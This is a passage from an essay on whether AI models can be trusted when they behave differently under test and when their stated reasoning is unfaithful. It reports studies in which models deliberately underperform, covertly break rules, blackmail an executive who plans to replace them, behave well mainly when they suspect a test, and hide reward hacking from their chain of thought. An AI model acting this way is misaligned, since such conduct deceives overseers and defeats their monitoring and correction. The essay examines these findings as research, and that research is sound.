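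The researchers then altered the model's internal activity, using a pattern they had taken from the model before its extra training. The altered model wrote code as it would in ordinary use, even when the cues of a test were still present. An internal state had therefore been registering that the situation was a test and affecting what the model wrote. That state helps explain the model's behaviour in some of the ways a belief would. We can reasonably say, as shorthand, that the model took the situation for a test and behaved as it did for that reason, though it doesn't follow that the model has beliefs in the full sense or that it could betray anyone.

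### Models that take a situation for a test

Hua and colleagues trained their model to treat tests differently, but language models can often recognize tests without such training. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked whether each came from an evaluation. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human baseline was 0.92. Models and people both did better on transcripts in which an AI system carried out tasks than on ordinary conversations.

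An AI system can recognize that it is being tested and still behave well for other reasons. An honest tax advisor may know that his boss audits his work, but he would be just as careful without the audits. To find out whether the audits matter, his boss would have to see how he works when he thinks nobody will check.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, came close to doing this with OpenAI in a September 2025 paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written principles before it acts, in this case principles against deceiving people or acting covertly. The researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. After the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to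 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model, and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini.

The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test of their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), so the researchers altered the reasoning to measure the effect of these mentions. The models acted covertly less often when the reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more often when it did not. The researchers concluded that awareness of being tested might account for part of the improvement. The experiment doesn't show that this awareness accounts for most of the improvement, and the training may also have worked as intended.

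Anthropic, another AI company, reported a similar pattern in *Agentic Misalignment* in June 2025. Its researchers put models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the scenario was real. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of cases where it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% where it stated that it was in an evaluation. This is only a correlation, since whatever led the model to either conclusion might also have affected its behaviour.

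Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. According to its system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test in about 13% of the conversations produced by an automated auditor. Researchers then suppressed internal representations connected with this awareness. In some tests the model misbehaved more often as a result, though by Anthropic's account generally no more than earlier Claude models. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on its awareness that it might be in a test.

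Testers have begun to treat good results from such models as weak evidence. Anthropic described one case in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. It reported that Apollo Research had found no serious misalignment in preliminary testing, but that the model had frequently mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

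More tests of the same kind would not help, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it classifies a situation as a test, and misbehaves 10% of the time when it does not. If it correctly classifies 90% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 1% of them, however many they run. If it also misclassifies 5% of real situations as tests, it will misbehave in 9.5% of real situations.

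Like the caretaker in version A, such a model behaves well only while it judges that it is in a certain kind of situation. But she is deluded, while the model's judgment that it is being tested is usually correct, which makes it more like Pritchard's slapdash tax advisor, whose work is good because his boss audits him. The advisor's clients benefit because the audits cover their own tax returns, but the model's users would rely on it after the tests were over.

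The deluded caretaker's true counterpart would be a model that behaved well because of a false belief, or something like one, that all its real work was a test. Like those who depend on the caretaker who believes in the prophet, its users would have reason to fear that it would discover its mistake. They might also worry that it would care less about harming real people if it took them for characters in an exercise. Baier's question about whether a relationship could survive disclosure also applies, because developers could not tell the model the truth without risking the behaviour they relied on.

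Once developers find that a model behaves well partly because it takes situations to be tests, they know one of its reasons, and it is a bad one to rely on. This justifies more caution than opaque systems warrant in general, but only for the models and behaviours in which developers have found this reason.

### How far stated reasoning can be believed

The father learned about the dead brother from the caretaker's own beliefs about where she got the dose. Developers can likewise read the chain of thought of many recent language models, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Much of the evidence about test awareness comes from these texts. They would make the models much less opaque if they reliably showed how the models reached their answers.

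Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

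They also trained a model in settings where it could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the problem. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Someone who read only its stated reasoning would often have found a plausible argument for the answer.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same problem without planting hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), they asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, which suggests that the arguments were rationalizations. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek's R1, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned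 at length.

The results differ from Chen's partly because the two studies measure different failures. A model can use a hint without mentioning it and still never contradict itself. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind also argued in 2025 that how much a chain of thought reveals depends on whether the model needs it. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but when a task is hard enough that the model has to work through it in text, the text is much more likely to reveal what the model is doing. Reading the reasoning may therefore be more useful for detecting complicated plans than simple biases.

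A model can also describe its method wrongly when it has nothing to gain by doing so. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network roughly estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. The model correctly answered 95, but when asked how it had got there, it described the school method of adding six and nine and carrying the one, which works but was not the method it had used.

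The caretaker's explanation in version B, that her brother dictates the dose, is bizarre but true of how she arrives at it, whereas Haiku's explanation of how it arrived at the sum was sensible but false. A father whose caretaker said she followed the doctor's sheet would normally believe her and stop worrying, but a user who reads an equally sensible explanation from a language model has less reason to stop worrying.

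The models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and the figures may not hold for later ones. Developers also can't assume that reasoning will become easier to read as models improve. Apollo Research and OpenAI warned that their own methods would become less dependable as models moved away from reasoning in standard English. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra* discussed reduced monitorability, meaning that people who read a model's reasoning are less able to tell what it is doing. If that continues, developers will have to rely more on experiments in which they change what a model takes its situation to be and observe what it does.
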